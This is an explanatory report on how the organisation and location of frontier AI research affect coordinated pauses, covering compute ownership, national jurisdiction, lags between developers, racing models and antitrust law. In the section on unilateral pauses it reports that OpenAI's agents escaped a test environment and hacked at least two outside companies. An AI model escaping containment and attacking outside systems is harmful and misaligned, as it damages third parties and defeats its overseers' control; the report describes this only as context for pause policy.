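# How the Location and Organisation of Frontier AI Research Affect Coordinated Pauses

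## What a coordinated pause is and how frontier research can be organised

A coordinated pause in artificial intelligence (AI) is a halt or slowdown of specified research that two or more developers or states observe on shared terms. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), signed by 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most capable models, asked the US government to help make such a pause possible. It called for support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. They turned to a government because companies and countries all face competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and because nobody yet has the technical or legal means to slow everyone at once.

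Company leaders followed on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) traces their statements over nine hours. In the morning, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower development. Elon Musk of SpaceX and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed by early afternoon, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct that evening. They were not endorsing a stop. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Critics doubted the motive. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether an industry in an outright race should police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning.

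The request concerns rival companies in rival countries. It might be easier to carry out if the research were organised differently, for instance as a network of laboratories under common rules, as one favoured company in each country, or as a single laboratory. One order is enough to stop a single laboratory, but somebody has to be able to make its director give that order, and outsiders have to be able to tell whether the staff obeyed. A foreign rival may also still carry on.

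### What the work consists of

An AI model is physically a very large set of numbers called weights. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips adjust these weights, often for weeks or months, to improve the model's performance. The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Frontier research is the work that trains or improves the most capable models, including those that companies have not released.

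The main input to frontier research is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that a developer runs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two countries, divides compute among three uses: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. All three use the same chips, so a pause that lets a company keep serving customers also leaves it with much of the equipment it would need to break the pause.

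### What stops, who stops and for how long

Large training runs are the obvious thing for a pause to stop. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a cap on the compute that anyone may use to train a model. Finke points out that this would not amount to a pause, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve models trained within the cap. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) addresses this by restricting research that contributes to frontier development, as well as prohibiting large-scale training.

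AI systems now write code and run experiments for their developers, so research partly consists of running models. The think tank IFP, which finds the word "pacing" vague, would target this automated research. It proposes that governments specify which activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. When a developer crosses a threshold, incentives would push it to shift chips and staff towards serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. Under this proposal, capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

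Most of these proposals put few limits on deployment, the release of models to users. Gan's model separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Such a pause ends the second danger, but the first continues, though it shrinks as safety research accumulates. In the baseline scenario each supplies half of the total risk of catastrophe, but that split is an assumption, so negotiators can't use it to decide whether deployment should stop too.

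A pause is unilateral when one developer stops and the others have no obligation to do the same. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman saying that the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. No competitor had to pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) cites Anthropic's objection that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

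However, a leader that halted alone would not lose its lead at once. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a halted leader, because 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. The figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a leader could stop alone for a limited time before being caught.

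How long a pause should last, and what should end it, has received less attention than what it should forbid. Finke calls a condition for loosening the limits a relaxation condition, and one that ends the agreement for good a termination condition. None of the treaties in Finke's survey, which runs from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate, sets specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly set out how a state may leave. If a pause agreement has only an expiry date, nobody can dispute whether that date has arrived, but developers who expect the agreement to lapse will spend the time preparing for the restart.

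Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the pause. If the parties cannot agree on them, they may extend the term by two years or let the agreement end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. The 2025 draft treaty has no fixed term because its drafters intend it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous.

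The length of a pause also matters because, if compute keeps growing while everyone complies, a party that secretly resumes work reaches the frozen frontier sooner in the third year than in the first. In Gan's worked example, voluntary cooperation holds for about nineteen months. Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, would need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or firmer safety commitments than that example assumes.

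Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, and a full pause is its extreme case. The distinction matters in current politics. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, reports that in January 2026 Amodei still thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on. By November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, backed slowing down but still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A pause is a simpler rule to write than a limit on speed, because a limit requires the parties to first agree on how to measure speed, or settle for a stand-in such as the share of compute that each may spend on capability research.

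### Three ways to organise the research

A federated research network consists of independent laboratories that have their own managers and budgets but share rules, funders or results. The laboratories that study dangerous viruses are an example. Their researchers work for universities and government institutes but share biosafety rules and large funders, and the field has suspended particular experiments more than once.

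A national champion is a company, or one of a few, that a state favours and protects as its leading developer without running it directly. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a possible AI national champion as a single publicly traded American company that the government helps with subsidies, tax breaks and antitrust waivers, while restricting its competitors' access to advanced chips. American weapons makers such as Lockheed Martin are close to being national champions today. Bostrom notes that the government typically owns no part of these firms. It steers them by being their main customer, by placing its own employees in their plants and by using its legal power to put its orders ahead of others.

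A single centralised laboratory does all the frontier research of a country or coalition as one project under one chain of command. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a similar US National Project for AI, which would probably absorb friendly developers and block adversaries.

None of the three describes American AI companies well. They have separate managers, as laboratories in a network do, but few common rules, and the state has not picked one of them to win. Some politicians want the companies to work more like a network. In a September appeal published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on them to agree on a framework for pacing. At the centralised end of the range, there is no publicly known AI example. Bostrom knew of no frontier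 project under a national government or an international organisation in mid-2025. Evidence about how a centralised AI laboratory would behave therefore has to come from other fields.

### Decision-makers and places

The number of independent decision-makers in AI research and the number of places where the work is done vary separately, but discussions of "centralising" research tend to treat them as the same thing.

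| | Work in one place | Work in many places |
|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker | A laboratory on a single campus | The Manhattan Project, with main sites in three US states; a company with data centres in several countries |
| Several decision-makers | Rival companies in one city, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco | Virus laboratories on several continents |

The number of decision-makers determines how many parties must agree to a pause and then order it. The number of places where the work is done determines how many buildings inspectors must visit and how many governments have legal power over part of the work. A merger that put several companies under one director but left their staff and data centres where they were would reduce only the number of decision-makers.

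Even the first change might be smaller than it looks. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that teams inside a single project could keep racing one another. It also argues that a very large single project could be more exposed to theft than several small ones. Some openings for an attacker increase with the number of projects, because each has its own security system, but others increase with the number of people and buildings.

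The location of data centres can also give power to people outside a company's chain of command. Bostrom suggests spreading a company's data centres over several countries to make it harder for any one government to seize the company. Host states could take over the machines in their territory as a last resort, or hold keys that disable critical hardware when enough of them act together. Bostrom suggests this to protect investors, but it would also give foreign governments a way to enforce a pause on a company that answers to a single board.

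Many real and proposed institutions are mixtures. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is one organisation that answers to many member states, while teams from universities around the world run its experiments. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for AI" and suggests that development might be easier to keep safe and secure in one international institution than in scattered projects. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on Intelsat, which governments founded to own a global satellite communications system. In both designs a single body does the work, but stopping it might take a vote among its members. Control of a champion is mixed in a different way, since its board can decline to build something and its host government can forbid it. A pause may also change the structure. One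 exit that Finke considers is to create a joint global project while everyone else stays under the original limits.

### Four properties that a pause depends on

The first property to compare across these structures is the ability to halt work. It depends on stop authority, the recognised power of a named person or body to order a halt, not just to advise one. Without it, a government or company can agree to a pause but may be unable to carry it out.

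Safety culture means the shared habits that determine whether staff report danger, whether managers listen, and whether people stop when told. A pause depends on it because the staff closest to the models are often the first to see a reason to stop, and are also well placed to ignore an order to pause.

Monitoring lets each party check that the others have stopped, and few would stay stopped without that assurance. Amodei's September plan relies on embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists with the same access as employees. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that they would have offices, badges and company laptops, and that Altman promised OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting them.

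Information security keeps weights and methods from leaking. A pause needs it because anyone who steals a frontier model's weights gets its abilities without a training run, and leaked methods help developers outside the agreement catch up.

These properties can work against one another. Gan cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An evaluator with access to a laboratory can check on its work but could also leak its secrets. Gan's model includes only the resources that monitoring uses, so it understates the burden of inspection where secrecy matters.

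## Finding who would have to stop and where they work

Anyone arranging a pause needs a list of the developers it has to cover. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX) are the obvious start, because they probably have more computing power than any other AI developers. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates how much each of them was using at the end of 2025. It gives the figures in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. The estimates are rough. Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among the laboratory, cloud customers and other products.

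The site counts in the table come from Epoch AI's list of large data centres, which includes some that are still under construction.

| Developer | Main research base | Compute in use, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Large data centres listed, by owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco | 1.74 million | 12: Oracle 5, Microsoft 4, SoftBank 2, G42 1 |
| Google DeepMind | London, with large teams in California | 1.58 million | 17: all Google |
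| Anthropic | San Francisco | 1.19 million | 6: Amazon 3, SpaceXAI 2, Fluidstack 1 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Menlo Park, California | 1.00 million | 6: all Meta |
| SpaceXAI | Palo Alto, California | 0.62 million | 1: its own, shared with tenants |

Not all five have leading models, but Moonshot, a Beijing start-up outside the group, does. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 23 October 2026) compares scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 55. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53. Moonshot's main Chinese rivals are Alibaba and DeepSeek in Hangzhou and Z.ai in Beijing.

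Google DeepMind is the only one of the five headquartered outside California. British law covers its London staff, but its parent company is American and all 17 of its listed data centres are in the United States. The British government could order the London researchers to stop, but it could not switch off their machines, and colleagues in California could continue the same project.

### The owners of the data centres

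OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

A provider that runs a data centre can physically stop a tenant's work by cutting the power or the network connection. Whether it is allowed to do so depends on rental contracts that are mostly secret, and it would lose the rent. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for SpaceXAI's whole Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of its neighbour, Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). SpaceXAI is well placed to see whether Anthropic's chips have gone idle, but it is also a competitor, so Anthropic would have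 reason to worry about its power to shut them off.

No single compute provider could stop either company. Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, and OpenAI has added Amazon and Google to its older suppliers, so the providers would have to act together. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers in the table used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems and smaller developers' models. A company outside the pause could rent some of this compute, so providers would need to turn away large new training customers as well as suspend existing ones.

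### Countries and their legal powers

As of October 2026, the United States had 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 and China had about 10 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's estimate for May 2025 gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15 per cent, but it covered known clusters of chips, so China's share did not necessarily fall. The European Union had less than 5 per cent in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

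The Chinese figures are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its count of Chinese systems as a lower bound. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total. A pause that relied on official sales records would miss these chips, which is one argument for tracking chips directly.

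The largest known sites are American. In late November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.48 million H100-equivalents, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 1.02 million and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at 0.82 million. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 for Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei is larger, at about 130,000.

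The US government therefore has legal power over most of the companies and most of the machines, and has already intervened once against a frontier model. According to Astral Codex Ten's July 2026 essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable because of fears about hacking and terrorism, then allowed it back after Anthropic promised more safeguards. That ban covered a product, and an order to stop unreleased research would go further. US states also have some influence through permits. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the developer put gas turbines for its Memphis site across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

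The Emirati company G42 owns Stargate UAE, which OpenAI will use. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million by the start of 2028, more than Colossus 2 has now. The United States could give orders to OpenAI, but the Emirati government has authority over the building. The site is also exposed to war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Iran's military has publicly threatened it.

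European governments could directly stop only a little frontier training. Together, all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle alone. A site at Sines in Portugal, where the cloud company Nscale owns the chips and Microsoft uses them, had about 32,000 H100-equivalents in April, with plans for 470,000 by September 2027.

Some countries without a leading developer would matter too. A data centre in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in April, twice as many as Zhangbei, and Epoch AI lists no user for it. Chan told a US congressional committee that Chinese developers probably keep up partly by using computing power overseas (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). Inspectors who visited only China and the United States could not check the work done overseas.

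The set of large data centres will also change during a long pause. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. For a six-month pause, negotiators could work from a list of sites that already exist or are under construction. During a two-year pause, a company could get approval for a new site in the United Arab Emirates or the United States and begin operating it.

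### One training run in several places

In a training run, chips process different pieces of data and repeatedly combine their results. This is simplest when the chips are close together, but Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes a growing effort to train across several buildings and campuses, citing Google's clusters around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio.

Epoch AI estimates that three Google sites, in Omaha, nearby Papillion, and Council Bluffs across the river in Iowa, each had between 80,000 and 160,000 H100-equivalents by June 2026. If Google linked them, they would have about 380,000, roughly as many as the world's largest single site had in October 2025. A limit on the size of training runs would have to apply to the linked sites as a whole. Otherwise, each site could pass inspection while a run across all three broke the limit.

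Shutting one campus would not necessarily end such a run either. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so Google could resume training from the latest copy at the other two sites, though more slowly. Inspectors would have to cover all three sites, which are in two states, but a single order from Google's management would stop training at all of them.

Smaller experiments are even easier to move. Most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A pause that covers this work has to apply at every site where a developer can run it, which for Google DeepMind means at least the 17 sites in the table.

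Training on widely scattered hardware is much further behind. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised run had reached about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a frontier model by July, and even that run used specialised AI chips. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated that training compute was growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gap is a lag of about four and a half years. The gap in ability would be smaller, since better methods get more out of the same compute.

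Ordinary phones and computers are even less suitable, because they have little memory and slow connections. The Plan A scenario estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. A government might conceivably use that many, but not in secret. For now, a pause can focus on data centres.

### How many developers a pause has to include

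*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* includes among its open research questions how international a halt needs to be, and on what time scale. The answer depends largely on how far behind the other developers are, because a company outside the pause can keep working and catch up with those that stopped. An effective pause therefore has to include everyone who could catch up before it ends.

The most recent estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), measures how long open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, took to match earlier scores of closed ones. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It counts Google's Gemini models as American, although DeepMind is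 based in London. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private results may be the better guide.

How quickly a follower closes the gap is also uncertain. It might progress at the leaders' former pace and close a three-month lag in three months, or it might take twice as long, as in Gan's scenario. The table applies both assumptions to the published lags.

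| Developer outside the pause | Lag | Reaches the frontier at the leaders' former pace | Reaches it if catching up takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 3 months | Month 3 | Month 6 |
| Amazon | 6 months | Month 6 | Month 12 |
| Best open-weight developer, on private tests | 8–10 months | Months 8–10 | Months 16–20 |
| Best Chinese developer, at the largest gap since 2023 | 14 months | Month 14 | Month 28 |

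A six-month pause would need OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and probably Moonshot. Adding Meta and SpaceXAI would be prudent because they have enough chips to move quickly. This makes six companies, and Amazon is a borderline case. If the private tests are right, however, Moonshot could not catch up in time, and the five American-owned companies could pause for six months without any Chinese participation. The lags compare only released models. Companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the true frontier may be further away than the table suggests.

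For a two-year pause, at least ten developers would have to stop: the same six plus Amazon, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Microsoft might be an eleventh, since Epoch AI does not know how large Microsoft's own frontier effort is. Under nearly every assumption in the table, the best Chinese developer would reach the frontier within two years, so a pause of that length needs the Chinese government or Chinese companies to take part.

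A shortage of chips could delay Chinese developers. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent of the AI compute that Nvidia does in 2026. Chan says Chinese developers partly make up for the shortage with efficient designs and distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). During a pause, they would have no newer American models to learn from, but they would still have their own researchers, whose innovations Chan considers genuine.

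Even a list of ten names might be too short for a two-year pause, because newcomers could start from Moonshot's open weights. They would still need a great many chips to improve on those weights. The longer the pause, the more sense it makes to list the owners of large data centres instead of today's leading developers.

### Comparison with the three structures

Competing firms do the frontier research in the United States, but they also depend on one another. Google sells computing power to Anthropic and OpenAI, even though its models compete with theirs. SpaceXAI rents chips to Anthropic and Google. These contracts tie the companies together somewhat as shared funders tie together the members of a federated network.

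The Chinese state guides the AI industry through national plans, but the term "national champion" fits the country's chip makers better than its model developers. Chan compares China's drive for chip self-sufficiency to the Manhattan Project and says that Huawei has taken the lead in coordinating the country's chip factories and equipment makers. For AI models, official plans focus mostly on spreading the technology through manufacturing, health care and government services, and several developers compete to build the best model.

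Those developers also share more than American ones do. They publish weights and detailed technical reports, and Z.ai has adopted a DeepSeek method for reducing computation and memory use. They exchange results like a federated network, but the state has the power to stop all of them. Astral Codex Ten expects that a Chinese government ban on producing open-weight models would be effective, but that an American ban on hosting them would not.

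Europe's plans come closest to a network with shared public equipment. The European Commission wants to support large computing centres, called AI Gigafactories, across the EU. It received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but a year later nobody had begun construction. For now, Europe's most important frontier researchers work for Google in London, outside the EU.

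## Getting several developers to agree

A six-month pause would need about six companies to agree, and a two-year pause at least ten. Either would probably be easier with fewer developers, because each extra one adds a chance that somebody misjudges the danger, more rivals may race harder, and a deal among many is harder to reach. These effects depend on how the developers make decisions as well as on how many there are.

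### One mistaken developer

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem of misjudgement in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They considered a group of people who want the same good result, where each person can take an action alone and has to guess whether it would help or harm. If the action would be harmful, most of them may guess correctly while the most optimistic one guesses wrong and acts. One such error is enough to cause the harm, so the risk is higher in a larger group.

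Suppose that continuing frontier research is dangerous, and that each of *n* developers wrongly judges it safe with probability *p*. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one continues is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10 per cent, that probability is 10 per cent for one developer, 27 per cent for three, 41 per cent for five and 65 per cent for the ten developers in a two-year pause.

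In practice, AI developers' errors are probably not independent, because developers read the same papers, hire from one another and run similar tests. A danger that one of them misses may escape the others too. If their errors coincided completely, the figure would stay at 10 per cent however many developers there were. If half of each developer's errors came from a blind spot that all of them share, it would be about 28 per cent for five developers. But shared blind spots also make it more likely that nobody raises the alarm. With this shared blind spot, all five developers would be wrong in 5 cases out of 100, compared with 1 in 100,000 if their errors were independent.

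The formula assumes that any developer may carry on alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that each should defer to the group's judgement, which the members could find by voting. If a majority vote bound five developers with independent errors, they would wrongly continue in about 0.9 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for a single laboratory with the same error rate. Even with the shared blind spot, the vote would go wrong only half as often as the single laboratory. The curse therefore supports binding joint decisions, and a merger is only one way to get them. A merged laboratory would also lose the second opinions that separate developers provide, unless it kept independent teams to check its work.

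The voting rule matters too. If starting a pause needs everyone's agreement, one mistaken developer can block it, which recreates the unilateralist's curse. Requiring everyone's agreement to restart would be very safe, but one over-cautious developer could then keep harmless work shut down.

### Racing to finish first

Developers who all wanted the same result might accept such a vote, but AI companies also want to win. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team gets a random level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care finishes first. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. If it isn't safe, every team gets nothing.

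A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's skill, the leader can use its lead to take more care. In equilibrium, its care equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to the maximum of 1. If it took more care than that, the runner-up would gain by taking less care and overtaking it. Adding teams tends to shrink the lead, so the winner takes less care. If no team knows any skill level, even its own, each has to choose a level of care that suits an average race. The table gives the resulting risks when skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum.

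| Teams | Risk of disaster if no team knows any skill level | Risk if every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

In both columns, the risk rises with the number of teams, but enmity matters about as much. When skill is public, five teams with half the enmity face the same 67 per cent risk as two teams with full enmity. But extra teams lower the risk when each team knows only its own skill and skill counts for much more than care in deciding the winner. The best of five teams is more likely than the best of two to be good enough to win without cutting corners.

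In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, knowing more about rivals raises the risk because a leader that knows it is barely ahead takes hardly any care. Monitoring might therefore make a race more dangerous. However, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites a newer two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The earlier model also leaves out a use of monitoring, because its teams choose once and cannot make a deal, so they have no use for information about compliance. Parties to a pause do need that information, and an inspector could tell them whether a rival has stopped without telling them how good its best unreleased model is.

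### What would persuade a laboratory to slow down

Gan's own model quantifies the pressure to race in the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the rest serves customers.

A laboratory that does more capability research finishes sooner, but it reaches each level of capability with less safety research done. In the main scenario, this raises the hazard, meaning the chance per month of a catastrophe. All laboratories share this hazard, because a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of them all.

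The laboratories also compete for a commercial prize, such as the leading position in the market. Finishing earlier makes a laboratory more likely to win, but not certain to. A laboratory a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are level.

Gan then calculates how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard before a laboratory accepted it. This amount is the hurdle:

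hurdle = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)Π / (Π + *NB*)

- *N* is the number of laboratories.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, the value a laboratory loses by waiting a month for its payoff. Gan sets it at 0.25 per cent.
- κ (kappa) measures how strongly the prize depends on finishing early. It is 0.075 per month, so a one-year head start multiplies the odds against a rival by 2.5.
- Π (capital pi) is the value of the prize.
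- *B* is what each laboratory is worth without the prize. Gan makes the prize three times as large.

With three laboratories, finishing a month sooner is worth 2.75 per cent to each, of which 0.25 comes from the earlier payoff and 2.5 from better odds of winning the prize. A laboratory that slows down alone reduces only the hazard from its own research, which is a third of the total. So it will wait only if a month's delay by all three would cut the total hazard by at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 per cent. These hazard percentages are sums of monthly hazards, and such a sum is close to a probability only when it is small.

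| Laboratories | *Nr* (% a month) | Prize term (% a month) | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute for capability research | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 15 | 81% |

The first row also describes three laboratories under a common rule that sets the same research share for each. Whoever sets the rule takes the whole hazard into account, and no laboratory can win the prize by going faster. The three laboratories finish in 18 months if they race and in 69 months under the rule. Merging all three into one would have the same effect in the model as the rule. A partial merger is a poor substitute, because going from three laboratories to two would achieve only about a third of the reduction in risk.

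The table assumes that the total danger at a given pace stays the same however many laboratories there are. If each laboratory adds the full amount of danger, the pressure from the prize peaks at three laboratories, and adding a fourth does not necessarily make the others go faster. The total risk still rises with each added laboratory up to five, the largest number Gan calculated.

A laboratory that slows down alone achieves little. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent of its compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule, because the other two still produce most of the danger. If the prize were smaller, rivals might respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up. A joint pledge would not hold by itself either. At the common pace, another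 month of delay reduces the hazard by only 0.25 per cent, but each of the three laboratories requires 8.3 per cent to justify waiting, so each would gain by breaking its promise.

### How far to trust the numbers

These figures are all illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose κ so that three racing laboratories would spend half their compute on capability research, which makes the racing time an assumption and the 69 months a result. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the three-laboratory hurdle falls to 1.7 per cent, and the common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

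In the model, delay helps only because safety research makes later systems less dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much protection this research provides. If it provided none, delay would only prolong exposure to existing AI systems, and even laboratories under a common rule would have no reason to slow down.

A foreign rival could also make a 69-month schedule unrealistic. If the common rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, the laboratories take 30 months and the probability of catastrophe is 47 per cent. This is still much better than racing, but it loses most of the benefit shown in the headline comparison.

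### Sharing every finding

In the same model, laboratories slow to the coordinated pace without any rule if each publishes all its capability findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, so the prize is no longer a reason to go faster. Each laboratory's research also advances all the others and increases the danger from all of them, so each laboratory has to consider the whole hazard when it chooses its pace. The hurdle falls to 0.25 per cent, however many laboratories there are.

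This favours an open federated network, whose members could stay independent and still have no reason to race. Only removing the prize would be less effective. Three separate laboratories with no prize would take 55 months, because each would still ignore most of the hazard it adds.

In practice, sharing is much less complete. A laboratory that publishes a method six months after finding it has a six-month head start. DeepSeek and Z.ai release weights and technical reports, but only once a model is ready. Laboratories also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. The findings they do publish reach foreign rivals who may be outside the network.

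Unequal resources would be another difficulty. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using nearly three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, so it could probably turn a shared method into a better model first. Gan, however, assumes that laboratories with the same findings reach each milestone together. A network might have to share compute as well as findings to remove the incentive to race.

### A pause that starts with a failed test

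Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes how a pause could start without a vote. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a test, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models. The other developers receive a warning and pause similar work. The developers then investigate, add safeguards and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

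Because one failed test can stop everyone under this scheme, a larger group has more chances to notice a danger but also more chances of a false alarm. Developers do not publish related research during the pause, whereas Gan's model has complete sharing. Secrecy may be wise when a finding is dangerous, but it leaves the developer that made the finding with a lead over the others.

Alaga and Schuett consider four versions of a coordinated pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses each under American antitrust law, which protects competition.

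| Version | What the developers commit to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press them to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with one another to test, warn and pause | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, whose warning about any developer's model stops them all | Uncertain; independent, objective tests would help |
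| Legal requirement | Obeying a law or regulation | None |

The mutual auditor would simplify negotiations. Ten developers would need 45 contracts if every pair signed one, but only ten if each signed with a single auditor. A federated network could adopt this arrangement without giving anyone control over its members' other work.

### The law on agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on such agreements, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without considering any benefits, which lawyers call the per se rule. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

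A pausing agreement looks like a restriction of output, since rivals promise not to develop or supply something. Felstead therefore sees a considerable risk that a court would apply the per se rule. Using a mutual auditor might make the court more likely to apply the rule of reason instead, but each company would still be stopping because of a competitor's test result.

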